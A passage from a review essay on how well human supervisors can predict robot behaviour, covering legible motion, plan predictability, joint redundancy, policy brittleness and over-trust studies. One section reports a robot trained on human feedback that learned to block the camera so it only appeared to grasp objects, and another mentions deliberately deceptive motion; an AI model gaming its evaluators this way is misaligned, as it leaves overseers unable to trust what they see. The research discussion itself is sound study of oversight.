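The same researchers then tested 15 people with a six-joint arm and two boxes 8 centimetres apart. Legible assistance reduced the effort people put into the controls by 27% and raised their ratings of how intuitive the robot was from 5.1 to 8.3 out of 10, but each reach took 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9. Liu and colleagues did not stop the arm to ask for predictions, because this would have disrupted the task and added risk. Their accuracy figures therefore come only from the test with a dot on a screen.

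Researchers working on legged and wheeled robots have begun to ask people more directly what they expect. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) showed 210 people short videos of a four-legged robot and asked them what it would do next, how confident they were and how much they trusted it. The videos included expressive movements, lights, text and sound, and in some of them the signals contradicted each other.

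A robot's final goal may also be the wrong thing to convey. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) compares hallway robots that signal their destination with ones that signal which side they will pass on. Its hypothesis is that people infer the passing side faster and more accurately. That is plausible, since a pedestrian about to meet a robot has little use for knowing its final destination.

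Researchers are also adding legibility to learned policies. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) presents a system that can increase or decrease legibility, but tests it on simulated reaching tasks and leaves studies with human participants to future work. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) criticises an earlier learned method for ignoring how ambiguous the scene is and for needing hand-tuned settings. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) describes the effect of legible motion on a human supervisor's corrections as largely unexplored.

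### Plans whose opening reveals the rest

Often the supervisor knows the goal but not the order of the steps. If a robot has to clear five objects from a table, the goal is obvious and the question is which object comes next. Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, developed a planner that chooses its first t actions so that an observer can infer the rest. They call this property t-predictability and model it as

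P(rest | opening, goal) = exp(−βc(rest)) / Σ exp(−βc(alternative))

where c is the cost of finishing the task in a given order, and the sum covers every way to finish from the point where the opening ends. The coefficient β describes how closely the observer expects the robot to stick to the cheapest option. At zero, the observer considers all orders equally likely.

Suppose one opening leaves two ways to finish, with lengths of 10 and 10.5. With β = 1, the observer gives the shorter one a probability of 0.62. If another opening leaves routes of 11 and 14, the shorter one gets 0.95, so the planner chooses that opening even though the remaining route is longer. The length of the opening cancels out of the formula, so it doesn't penalize a strange first move.

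In an online experiment whose analysis included 200 people, participants saw a robot visit the first zero, one or two of five or six targets on a screen, then predicted the order in which it would visit the rest. They did best when the number of visits they had seen matched the number the planner was designed for, although after two visits the planner designed for two was not significantly better than the planner designed for one. Across layouts and conditions, the model's expected success rates had a correlation of 0.87 with people's actual success rates (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 0.91). The model was therefore good at identifying which plans people would find hard to predict, but the correlation is not the share of predictions people got right. The researchers had picked layouts in which the method was expected to give a large benefit, so the gain in an ordinary layout may be smaller.

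The planner designed for two visible targets began in ways that confused and frustrated many participants. One who had seen fewer than two targets wrote that it "almost seemed like it was trying to trip me up on purpose". Fisac and colleagues suggest optimising for several values of t, the number of visible targets, at once.

They also ran an in-person study in which 14 people tried to steer a toy robot to targets before a larger autonomous robot reached them. Participants succeeded significantly more often when the autonomous robot used the planner designed for one visible target than when it took the shortest route, and 12 of the 14 preferred working with it. Better prediction helped participants act, which is closer to what a supervisor needs than naming a sequence on a screen.

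The same idea applies to continuous motion. A robot could choose the narrower of two passages to the same place because that passage leaves fewer plausible ways to continue. Its route would be easier to predict but would leave less room for error, so a designer should not treat predictability as a substitute for safety.

### Coarse patterns and simplified representations

All of these formulas assign probabilities to exact trajectories or sequences, but people may think in broader categories. *Using High-Level Patterns to Estimate How Humans Predict a Robot will Behave* (Parekh, Bramblett and colleagues, 2024) proposes that people recognise a pattern, such as a car merging into their lane, and then make an approximate prediction that fits it. The researchers built a neural network that has to summarise recent movement as one of a small set of codes before it predicts the next actions. After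 the network was trained on simulated highway driving, different codes corresponded to merging left, merging right and going straight.

They compared this network with a standard one that can summarise movement in finer gradations. Twenty-two people completed ten trials on a simulated highway and ten on an obstacle course. In each trial, they watched four complete interactions and a fragment of another lasting 5 to 7 time steps, then predicted the robot's next three actions from five different starting positions. The network with a small set of codes matched participants' predictions significantly better in both settings (p < 0.01). On the obstacle course, this network sometimes predicted that the robot would go to the bottom-right goal when participants expected the bottom-left one.

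The experiment measured how well the networks matched people's predictions of the robot, not whether those predictions were correct. It is also weaker evidence for coarse thinking than it may seem, because the network with a small set of codes also predicted cars' actual movements better in recordings of real traffic. If participants were often right, any network that predicts motion better would also match them better, whether or not people think in categories.

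Stronger evidence that people simplify comes from research on planning. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, propose that people choose which details of a problem to include before they work out a plan. They define the value of a simplified representation c as

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|

where π_c is the plan that looks best under that representation, U is how well the plan works in the real situation, and |c| is the number of details included. In a maze where each step costs one point, including an obstacle also costs one. An obstacle that would add four steps if the person overlooked it is therefore worth including, while one that never affects the route is not.

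In the first experiment, 161 people each solved 12 mazes with seven obstacles, then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. The model predicted which obstacles they noticed. Another 78 people solved mazes in which some important obstacles lay far from the best route, and the model predicted which obstacles they would remember. To test whether simply looking at the maze or moving through it could explain these results, the researchers had 88 people view the same patterns without planning and 80 follow a trail of markers through the mazes. The model still helped to explain the planners' memories after accounting for these groups. In another version, people had to uncover obstacles with the mouse, and they tended to inspect those that were useful for planning according to the model.

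Choosing the best simplification in advance could take as much work as solving the full problem. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) proposes a model in which people avoid this by building the simplification as they go. They start with a sparse picture, simulate what will happen, use the simulation to guide where they look next, and add an object only when it turns out to matter. The model makes useful predictions even though it includes only a small fraction of the objects in the scene.

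### The case that a supervisor can cope

Together these findings are the strongest argument that a person can supervise a complex robot. Nobody could compute a safe set for the humanoid NEO on a grid, but a supervisor who wants to know which of six objects NEO will clear from a table next has only six possibilities to compare. Adding finger joints doesn't increase that number. It affects the inference only if it changes what the observer considers efficient, and the observer may be able to judge efficiency well enough from the distance between the hand and each object.

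The supervisor also doesn't have to imagine every link in motion. People can mentally simulate only one moving object at a time, but inferring a goal may require very little simulation. If people are good at selecting the details that matter, ignoring most of the robot is a sensible use of limited attention. Similarly, Dragan and Srinivasa point out that an approximate calculation that ignores whole parts of the cost function may describe the motion badly but have little effect on which goal seems most likely. Designers can help by having the robot exaggerate its reach or order its steps to reveal its goal. On this view, the supervisor's task gets harder as the number of things the robot might plausibly be doing grows, but only slightly harder as the number of joints grows.

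A coarse prediction is enough when a decision depends on a choice between a few distinct alternatives. The specialist watching Isaac 0 can stop it when it reaches for the wrong garment, whatever path its elbow takes. A person in a hallway can step left once the robot is clearly passing on the right. A coarse prediction is also enough to decide when to look more closely, for instance before a step that often fails.

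A coarse prediction is not enough when the decision depends on clearance, timing or force. During the same reach for the same shirt, the robot's elbow may pass just above somebody's arm or hit it. Similarly, a specialist who knows only that the robot will pull the sleeve can't tell whether the pull will drag the layer underneath along with it. The measure that Parekh and colleagues used compares the directions of the predicted movements but not their size, so a person who expected a car to move at half its real speed could still match perfectly, even though that mistake could keep a supervisor from stopping the car in time.

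The evidence on simplification has a similar gap. In the mazes, people planned their own route, could see every obstacle and knew exactly what an obstacle did. A supervisor has to decide which details matter before knowing what the robot will do. Someone watching a robot make a fold may reasonably ignore the elbow, since it rarely affects the result, and so be unprepared when it does. Ho and colleagues found that people noticed distant obstacles when these were relevant, so good simplification is possible. But it requires knowing what can affect the outcome, which may not be obvious with a learned policy.

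### When the observer assumes the wrong cost

Every inference from efficiency also depends on the observer and the robot agreeing on what is efficient. In the mug example, suppose the robot is going to B but curves around a cable the observer hasn't noticed. After traveling 2 units, it is 3 units from A and 4 from B. The observer gives A a probability of 0.73, although the robot is moving efficiently by its own measure. Legible motion can fail in the same way if the robot computes it with the wrong cost function, because the robot then exaggerates something the observer interprets differently.

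HERB is the clearest example from a real robot of observers expecting different motions. When motion planned to be predictable failed to match people's expectations, Dragan and Srinivasa asked five novices how they thought HERB would reach for the bottle, and got five different answers. One thought its hand was so big that it would have to swing wide to avoid the other object, another expected it to be more careful than a human, and a third expected it to move one joint at a time. The fourth thought it would grasp the bottle from above, and the fifth thought it would push against the other object for support. People had little to disagree about with the dot, but they inferred different abilities from HERB's body. Designers therefore can't make such a robot predictable to everyone by choosing one standard cost function. They might infer a cost function from each person's demonstrations or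 let people become familiar with the robot, although Dragan and Srinivasa expected, based on preliminary results, that familiarity alone would have severe limits.

Pagliarani and colleagues call the assumption of a shared cost "convenient but restrictive" and note that a humanoid's gaze and reach may point to different people. A body with more moving parts can therefore give an observer conflicting evidence about one goal. Also, a learned policy may not behave as though it were minimising any simple cost, especially in situations unlike its training.

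Robot motion can also be designed to mislead observers. Dragan used the mathematics of legibility to generate deceptive motion, and *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) describes earlier planning work that could inform a cooperative observer or mislead an adversarial one. A supervisor is more likely to face ordinary mistakes, which few studies have tested. Liu and colleagues say they did not directly examine cases where the robot was confident but wrong about the person's goal. Legible motion might make such an error easier to spot, but they warn that strong assistance could also make the error harder to ignore.

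The formula for inferring a goal is unreliable when a robot malfunctions, because it divides all the probability among the goals on the observer's list. Suppose that the hand starts 5 units from each mug and a fault makes it drift 2 units away from both, leaving it 6 from A and 7 from B. The formula still gives A a probability of 0.73, the same as when the hand was reaching straight for it, because it only compares the goals with each other. It does not account for the fact that a trip to either mug would now be at least 3 units longer than necessary. In the study with the exaggerating dot, however, some people concluded that the dot was heading for neither object. That conclusion can be right when a robot is faulty, but it is a false positive when a working robot is only exaggerating or following a cost that the supervisor does not know.

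## Why prediction gets harder as dimensions are added

Adding joints to a robot makes it only slightly harder to tell which object it is reaching for, but gives it more ways to reach that object, so a supervisor who has correctly inferred the goal may still not know where the robot's elbow will go. The supervisor also sees only part of the robot's state, and a learned policy can respond to changes the supervisor hasn't noticed. The number of joints may therefore not be the main reason a complex robot is hard to predict.

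### One goal, many postures

A robot is redundant when it has more degrees of freedom than its task fixes. For example, suppose an arm moves on a flat table and has three links, each one unit long, and its tip has to touch a point 2 units from the base. The point has two coordinates and the arm has three joints, so the task leaves one degree of freedom.

That quantity can be the angle φ between the last link and the line from the base to the target. By the law of cosines, the near end of the last link is then √(5 − 4 cos φ) units from the base. The first two links can span at most 2 units, so the posture is possible when 5 − 4 cos φ ≤ 4, or cos φ ≥ 1/4. The last link can therefore be at any angle up to about 75.5 degrees on either side of the line from the base to the target.

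The first two links can also bend to either side. When φ is zero, they must span 1 unit, so the elbow between them is 0.87 units to the left or right of the line. The tip and the last link are in the same place in both postures, but the two elbow positions are 1.73 units apart. Even an observer who considers only angles 10 degrees apart has 30 postures to choose from.

A human-like arm has similar freedom in three dimensions. Six numbers fix the hand's position and orientation, but each of NEO's arms has seven joints, so the elbow can swing around the line from shoulder to wrist while the hand stays still. If the upper arm and forearm are each 35 centimetres long and the wrist is 50 centimetres from the shoulder, the elbow moves on a circle 49 centimetres across. Joint limits and nearby furniture rule out part of the circle, but the rest may include a spot where someone is standing.

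The policy determines the robot's posture, so to predict where the elbow will be, a supervisor has to know how the policy divides the movement among the joints.

### How errors add up

Suppose a supervisor can predict any one joint's movement with 95% accuracy. If errors at different joints were independent, the chance of being right about all n joints would be 0.95ⁿ, which is 70% for 7 joints, 29% for 24, and 2% for the 75 joints of NEO. To be right about all 24 joints 95% of the time, the supervisor would need 99.8% accuracy on each.

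But the errors are not independent, because joints move together. When a robot closes its hand, all the finger joints curl, so a supervisor's predictions for those joints will be roughly right if they expected the hand to close and wrong if they expected it to open. The difficulty of prediction therefore depends on the effective dimension, the number of independent quantities needed to describe the motions the robot actually makes. If three patterns of movement accounted for all 24 joints and the supervisor predicted each pattern with 95% accuracy, they would be right about the whole body 86% of the time. For a humanoid replaying one recorded dance, the effective dimension is one, since the time elapsed determines the position of every joint.

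The effective dimension depends on the robot's policy as well as its body, and it can change while the robot is working. A robot might use the same few movement patterns for months, then depart from them when a motor weakens or it has to reach around a chair. A supervisor who relies on the usual patterns will predict worst in these cases, which are often the ones that need supervision.

Correlated errors can also make a prediction less accurate than independent ones. If the three-link arm is stretched out straight and the supervisor misjudges every joint by 5 degrees in the same direction, they will misplace the tip by 0.52 link lengths. If the direction of each error is random, they will typically misplace it by about 0.33. If the supervisor knows where the tip will be, their errors must cancel out at the tip but don't have to cancel out at the elbow. A supervisor who expected the elbow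 to bend left when it bent right would be exactly right about the tip's position but wrong about the elbow's by 1.73 link lengths.

### What a view leaves out

A supervisor who watches through a single camera has to predict movement in three dimensions from a two-dimensional picture. If a gripper 2 metres from the camera moves 10 centimetres straight towards it, the gripper stays in the same part of the picture and looks only about 5% bigger.

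The best-known case of people being misled in this way comes from an early experiment described in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which tested a method developed with DeepMind's safety team for training robots from human judgements. A person watches two short clips of a simulated robot and picks the one that is closer to the goal. The program finds a reward function that explains these choices, trains the policy to maximise it, and then shows the person more pairs of clips for which its reward estimate is least certain. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 judgements, which took the evaluator less than an hour, while the policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated practice.

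In another task, a robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The evaluators approved because they couldn't see the gap. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge.

The evaluators were judging what they had just seen, but a supervisor predicting the next movement from the same view would probably have expected the object to rise with the hand. Training also made the problem worse than a bad camera angle alone would have, because it reinforced whichever movement looked like a grasp, and collecting more judgements from the same camera would not help. *When Your AIs Deceive You*, a later post about evaluators who see only part of what happens, generalises from this case and argues that training on human feedback can encourage a system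 to do bad things that look better than they are.

Some quantities do not show in camera images until the robot moves. *Probing Invisible Actuation Shifts for Test-time Calibration of Visuomotor Policies* (2026) lists controller settings, stiffness, delays and outside forces as examples. The policies in that work also choose several actions at a time and carry them out before looking again, so if one of these quantities has changed, the robot starts moving without any sign that its motors will respond differently. A supervisor looking at the motionless robot has no sign of it either. Supervisors also should not expect a policy of this type to react at once if somebody reaches into the robot's path, unless the robot has a separate safety system.

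The robot may also be acting on a different view from the one the supervisor is watching. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested vision-language-action models on simulated tabletop tasks. With the outside camera blacked out and the wrist camera still working, three models succeeded 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of the time. With both cameras blacked out, success fell to nearly zero. *RoboLab* (2026), another simulated benchmark, found that successful runs often required the wrist camera to stay close to its original position, while the policies tolerated more movement of the outside camera. Someone watching from across the room may therefore see the arm well but have a poor view of what the policy is responding to.

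### Changes a supervisor may not notice

*Towards Pose-Robust Few-Shot Vision-Language-Action Models* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested how well π0.5, a vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence, controls a robot that is not quite where it was during training. The model succeeded in 96% of simulated episodes when nothing had moved, but in only 74% when the robot's base was shifted by 5 to 10 centimetres and turned by up to 15 degrees. About 6% of these shifts were physically impossible, for instance because the robot overlapped the furniture, and they account for a few of the failures.

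During training, the policy learns to turn a picture from a fixed camera into hand movements measured from the robot's base. If the base then moves 5 centimetres, a bottle on the table stays in the same place in the picture, but its position relative to the robot changes by the same amount. In that picture, only the arm appears to move. The wrist camera shows more of the difference, which may be why the policy still succeeds most of the time. Li and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that a shift of about 3 centimetres halved the success rate of a policy trained on a fixed base.

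Standard tests can hide this weakness. This experiment was based on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks that gives the robot's position in room coordinates. Those coordinates provide the policy with information about the shift that a real robot would not have. When the policy received them, the largest base shifts lowered performance by 10.5 percentage points instead of 22.

Fei and colleagues compared ten models under seven kinds of change and found much larger drops, but some of their changes were also much larger. They moved the outside camera up to twice as far away, or between 15 and 75 degrees around the scene, which any attentive supervisor would notice. They also changed the arm's starting joint positions by 0.1 to 0.5. If these numbers are in radians, as is usual, the changes were about 6 to 29 degrees, and a person could easily overlook the smaller ones on an arm with seven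 joints. The table compares some of the results, including one from a bottle experiment by Zhang and colleagues, discussed below.

| Change | Policy | Success before | Success after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base moved 5–10 cm, turned up to 15° | π0.5 | 96% | 74% | Li and colleagues |
| Outside camera moved 5–10 cm, turned up to 10° per axis | π0.5 | 96% | 82.5% | Li and colleagues |
| Both of these | π0.5 | 96% | 60.5% | Li and colleagues |
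| Different starting joint positions | π0 | 94.2% | 6.6% | Fei and colleagues |
| Outside camera moved, often by a lot | π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | Fei and colleagues |
| Different lighting | π0 | 94.2% | 79.6% | Fei and colleagues |
| Bottle turned by another 20° | LingBot-VLA-v2 | 100% | 0% | Zhang and colleagues |

The changes that affect a policy most may not be the ones people notice most. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) reports that six models averaged 95% success under different lighting, but only 58% when the camera changed and 60% when the robot did. In *RoboLab*, policies succeeded 90% to 100% of the time despite new shadows, shifts in colour and 500-fold changes in brightness. A supervisor would surely notice the lights dimming and might expect trouble, but would be less likely to notice that the robot had stopped 5 centimetres to the left. These experiments didn't measure what people notice,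 though, and lighting changes do harm some policies. The success rate of OpenVLA, which uses only an outside camera, fell from 76.5% to 4.4% when Fei and colleagues changed the lighting.

Policies can also ignore information that a person would consider decisive. When Fei and colleagues removed the instruction, one model did about as well as before on object-handling tasks. When they told models to pick up the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the models tended to carry out the original task. An observer who had heard the new instruction would have started out nearly certain that the robot would pick up the tomato sauce, and would usually have been wrong.

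Changes can also reduce a robot's success more in combination than their separate effects suggest. Fei and colleagues tested one model under several single changes and each pair of them, running 2,000 trials for each condition. If one change cut success to 80% of its normal level and another cut it to 70%, independent effects would leave 56% when both occurred. Success with pairs was consistently lower than this calculation would give. A supervisor who has seen the robot cope with a moved camera and with an unusual starting position may therefore be too optimistic when both happen together.

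Computer models built to predict what robots will do, called world models, make similar mistakes. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang et al., 2026) tested seven of them on 60 pairs of nearly identical simulated scenes. In each pair, a small change in an object's position, angle or size changed a policy's success rate by at least 30 percentage points. One policy went from succeeding every time to failing every time when a bottle's angle changed from −60 to −80 degrees. Four world models predicted that the policy would do better at the new angle, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points. Across all pairs and models, 95% of the predictions understated the size of the change.

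The policies' behaviour was consistent. When Zhang and colleagues reran them in the original simulator, the same scene was less reliable in 95% to 100% of cases, depending on the type of change. The best world model for each type identified that scene in only 59% to 76%. The failures were regular enough to predict in principle, but the models had not learned the pattern. Zhang and colleagues chose these scenes because the policies were sensitive to them, so the results do not show how common such sharp drops are. The experiment also does not show how well people would predict the failures, although a supervisor who has watched a few dozen successful grasps has much less data than a world model.

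One cause of this sensitivity is that policies learn from coincidences in their training examples. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) describes robots that base their decisions on the surroundings as well as the target, and perform drastically worse after a mild change to the environment. Fei and colleagues also found that several models coped well with extra objects on the table but did much worse when the target was in a new place, which suggests that they had partly memorised its old position.

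Small changes do not always affect performance. *GS-VLA* (2026) found that a policy stayed close to its best performance on two sets of tasks when the camera moved a little, but did noticeably worse on a third set after even modest movement. In tests by Li and colleagues, camera shifts of up to 5 centimetres did not reduce π0.5's performance. Engineers can correct some of the remaining sensitivity. Li and colleagues wrote software that uses the visible arm and the background to work out how far the base and camera have moved, then adjusts the images and commands. On a real robot arm, the success rate after such shifts was 36.7 percentage points higher with this software than with standard training.

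Correction is sometimes only partial. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) tested real robots from a camera position not used in training. On a headphone-stand task, a policy trained on several views succeeded in 5 of 30 attempts. An improved version succeeded in 14, and the remaining failures occurred partly because depth was hard to judge from the new angle. The improved version succeeded in all 30 attempts at a laptop-lid task, where the parts are larger and guide the movement. A supervisor who had seen only the laptop task would have had no reason to expect so many failures on the headphone-stand task.

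### How well people predicted a seven-joint arm

The experiments in *Familiarization to Robot Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) are one of the most useful sources on how accurately a person predicts a robot's movements, which research on whether a policy succeeds cannot show. A robot can learn from demonstrations how people expect it to move, but Dragan notes in her thesis that the standard method becomes intractable when there are many dimensions. She and Srinivasa therefore had people learn from the robot instead.

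They used HERB, the two-armed robot from their studies of legibility. HERB has 24 degrees of freedom, but the task was to reach for a bottle with its right arm, which has seven joints. Twenty-five people recruited online first watched videos of HERB doing this with the bottle in 13 places on a table, spaced 15 centimetres apart. The videos went from simple to complex, and the researchers told participants to try to learn how the robot moved.

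Before and after this training, participants took a test with six situations. Two came from the training set, two were altered versions with a different starting posture or an added obstacle, and two had the bottle in a new place. In each, participants saw a still picture of the robot, spent a minute imagining how the arm would move, and described the movement they expected. They then watched three videos of possible movements and chose the one that matched their prediction, or "none". The movements differed by at least 0.2 metres at the hand or the elbow, so participants did not have to spot tiny differences.

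Participants chose the correct movement out of three 62% of the time before training and 77% afterwards, compared with 33% for random guessing. They reached 84% in situations they had seen during training. They did not improve when the bottle was in a new place, although the study was too small to show that training worked less well there. They still rated their confidence in predicting HERB at 5.8 out of 7, and agreed that the videos would help them in new situations, where their predictions had not improved.

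The second experiment kept the robot and the task but changed how the robot divided its movement among its joints. In the first experiment, the planner had minimised

C = ∫ ‖ξ′(t)‖² dt

plus a cost for passing close to obstacles, where ξ′(t) is how fast the joints are moving at time t. This treats every joint equally. In the second, each joint had its own weight, with low weights for the shoulder and high ones for the wrist. As a simplified example, suppose the hand has to turn by 40 degrees and only the shoulder and wrist can contribute. With equal weights, the cheapest solution turns each by 20 degrees. If moving the wrist costs three times as much, the shoulder turns by 30 degrees and the wrist by 10. People do the opposite when they reach, so the new motion looked less natural.

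The 24 people in this experiment were right 34% of the time before training, which is about chance, and 48% afterwards. When the original motion was one of the options, participants chose it 48% of the time after training and chose the motion they had been trained on 43% of the time. Only 29% of their choices in those situations had been right before training, so training had changed their expectations, but it hadn't overcome their idea of how an arm ought to move.

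Dragan and Srinivasa then tested whether more practice would help. Groups that saw 21 or 29 examples instead of 13 were no more accurate, and the group that saw 29 did worse than the others. With more examples, people may form a general rule that is less accurate than their memory of particular cases. The drop could also be due to chance, since it was statistically significant in one analysis but not quite significant in another.

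### When better prediction brought people too close

In the last experiment, 16 people met HERB in person. The researchers asked them to stand beside the robot, as close as they could while still confident that its arm would not hit them when it reached for the bottle. Half then watched videos of the natural motion and half watched videos of the less natural one, and then everyone chose a position again.

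Before training, they stood an average of 84 centimetres away. Afterwards, they stood about 19 centimetres closer. On average, they then judged the edge of the safe area almost exactly, but about half of them stood where the arm could hit them. This included 5 of the 8 people who had seen the natural motion and 3 of the 8 who had seen the less natural motion.

This result shows why average accuracy is a poor measure of safety. If people's estimates are scattered evenly around the correct boundary, the average is correct but half of the people are in danger. The participants needed to leave a margin for their own uncertainty, and training seems to have reduced that margin more than it reduced the uncertainty. Their comfort ratings barely changed, from 6.5 to 6.6 out of 7, so asking them how comfortable they felt would not have revealed the effect.

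Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that less predictable motion may sometimes be safer because it discourages people from trusting the robot too much. The difference between 5 people and 3 is too small to support that conclusion. The increase in over-trust after training was only marginally significant (p = 0.059), and participants may have struggled to translate distances from a video to the real robot. But the risk of over-trust is serious enough that trainers should measure where supervisors stand and when they intervene, as well as their test scores.

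### Experiments that vary dimension

Dragan and Srinivasa used the same seven-joint arm throughout and varied how it used its redundancy, so their results don't show that seven joints are too many for people to predict. The way the arm used its redundancy had a large effect on accuracy. The gap between 77% and 48% may overstate that effect, because the researchers included the natural motion among the wrong answers wherever they could, which made the second test harder. Even so, accuracy before training was at chance for one kind of motion and well above it for the other, so an engineer cannot judge how predictable a robot will be from its number of joints alone.

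The test also measured a fairly easy kind of prediction. Participants had to recognise one movement out of three that were at least 0.2 metres apart, and the robot's other arm was not part of the task. A humanoid's supervisor has no list to choose from, and an error of less than 0.2 metres can cause a collision. Dragan and Srinivasa think their results are, if anything, optimistic, because they chose a narrow task with well-ordered examples and the first test may have told participants what to look for. They list the number of degrees of freedom as a question for future research.

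A direct experiment would ask people to predict the movements of the same robot arm as it reached for the same objects with three, five or seven joints unlocked. The policy would have to resolve the redundancy in an equally natural way in every version. Otherwise, the experiment would again mix the effect of the number of joints with the effect of how the robot uses them.

Dragan's earlier comparison of a dot, a human and HERB does not isolate the effect of the number of joints either, because the three also differed in appearance and familiarity.

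The most relevant experiment on the effect of dimension tested people working with an AI adviser rather than a robot. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal et al., 2019) examined how people learn when the adviser makes mistakes, so that they know when to overrule it. The experiment varied the number of features that described each case and the complexity of the rule that determined the adviser's errors. People worked less well with the adviser when there were more features or the rule was more complicated.

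Irrelevant features make prediction harder because they add possible rules that the supervisor has to rule out. Suppose a robot fails only when two yes-or-no features have particular values, for example when the shirt is dark and the sleeve is inside out. There are 12 possible rules like this with 3 features, 180 with 10, and 4,900 with 50. If the features vary independently, a perfect reasoner who looked only at failures would need to see about 3 of them to find the right pair among 3 features, and about 8 to find it among 50. At the 4% failure rate from the Japanese convenience stores, that would mean watching about 75 attempts with 3 features and 200 with 50. A perfect reasoner could therefore cope with many features, but a person who cannot keep track of over a thousand possible pairs would need far longer.

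Bansal and colleagues' result is more relevant to a policy's inputs than to the robot's joints. To learn when a folding robot will fail, a supervisor has to find the features that matter, much as a person does when learning when an adviser is wrong. This is probably harder with the robot, because nobody gives the supervisor a list of features and the important one may be a few centimetres' difference in the base's position. The result is less relevant to predicting how an arm will move, because joints are physically linked and usually follow familiar patterns. An extra joint might make little difference to the supervisor if it moves with the others, but could make a large difference if the policy uses it in an unfamiliar way.

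## Learning a robot's behaviour from examples and experience

A supervisor can watch only a small share of the situations a robot will meet. Dragan and Srinivasa's videos of a robot arm raised people's accuracy from 62% to 77% overall, but people did not improve when the arm reached toward a new place. Other researchers have tried to choose examples that reveal more about a policy, or have followed for weeks people who work near a robot.

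### Situations where the choice of action matters

Most of the time, a robot's behaviour reveals little. A car on an empty motorway can drift slightly left or right without consequence, but it has to slow down at once if the car in front brakes hard. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) calls the second situation a critical state and proposes showing people how a policy acts in such states. A supervisor who has seen the policy act correctly in a critical state can leave the robot alone in similar situations. If a dangerous situation is missing from the policy's critical states, the supervisor should take over when it arises.

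The calculation uses Q(s, a), the total reward the robot can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. A state is critical if

max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t

where t is a threshold. In other words, acting at random there would be much worse than acting well. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, instead rank states by the gap between the best and worst actions:

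I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

The two measures can rank states differently. Suppose a robot has four possible actions. In one state they are worth 10, 9, 9 and −50, so the robot only has to avoid the one bad action. In another they are worth 10, −20, −20 and −20, so it has to find the one good action. The first measure gives 15.5 and 22.5, so the second state ranks as more important. The other measure gives 60 and 30, so the first state does.

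Both measures are harder to apply to a robot with many joints. Amir and Amir acknowledge that theirs may not make sense when there are many possible actions, because an agent would never consider the worst one. A robot arm can slam into the table from almost anywhere, so nearly every state could count as important. To compute the average, Huang and colleagues divided a car's steering range into 200 values. Doing the same for seven joints would give 200⁷, or about 10¹⁶, possible commands. An engineer could instead average over a random sample, or use the same paper's second definition, under which a state is critical when the policy puts most of its probability on a few actions. Huang and colleagues found that definition less reliable. Both definitions also depend on what the policy has learned, so a dangerous state may not count as critical if the policy hasn't learned that it is dangerous.

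Huang and colleagues first tested 72 people with hand-picked states from the video game Pong. People who saw the policy take a wrong action trusted it significantly less. Leaving out a critical state did not significantly reduce trust, although it should have warned people that the policy might miss the ball. Almost half of those who had seen only correct actions still chose to take over in a situation much like one they had watched the policy handle.

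The second experiment used a highway simulator in which a neural network controlled only the steering. Sixty people judged two policies, one of which had trained for longer and handled some simple traffic situations that the other did not. Some participants saw ten critical states for each policy, while others saw random states or a one-minute recording. Only those who saw critical states chose to take over significantly more from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001). But they were also less inclined than the other groups to take over from either policy. Critical states therefore helped people tell the policies apart, but may also have made them slower to stop the worse one.

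Amir and Amir asked 40 people to watch clips of two agents playing Pacman and choose one to play on their behalf. The odds of choosing the better agent were 2.4 times as high with clips of important states as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of play. The opening clips were misleading because the best agent seemed to take risks early on. A supervisor who judges a new robot by its first hour could make the same mistake. In a second experiment with 48 people, leaving out near-duplicate clips helped with the hardest comparison. People's confidence was a poor indicator of their accuracy throughout. In one comparison, clips of important states made them significantly more accurate but no more confident.

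Choosing the better of two agents is a different skill from predicting what either will do. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that earlier studies of this kind focused mainly on how proficient people thought an agent was and whether they should trust it. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) came closer to a supervisor's task by asking people to predict an agent's actions in states that the summary had left out, using a grid world and an HIV simulator. Even a simulated highway is too complex for some summary methods, according to *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), which used HIGHLIGHTS there partly for that reason.

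### Demonstrations that narrow down the reward function

A supervisor who knew what the robot was trying to achieve could work out its behaviour in situations nobody had demonstrated. In *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022) therefore choose demonstrations that help people infer the robot's reward function. They argue that giving people the reward values would often not be enough, because it is hard to work out the best behaviour from a long list of them.

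The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as steps taken or puddles crossed. If μ lists the total of each feature along a path and w lists the weights, the path's reward is w·μ. A robot that always takes the best path must have chosen one that scores at least as well as any alternative, so

w·(μ(shown) − μ(alternative)) ≥ 0

Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, uses this method with a taxi that delivers a package on a grid of four by three squares. Every action costs 1, and driving through mud costs extra. Suppose the taxi takes six steps to go around a mud square when it could have driven through it in four. The path shown has two more steps and one fewer mud square, so

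2w_step − w_mud ≥ 0

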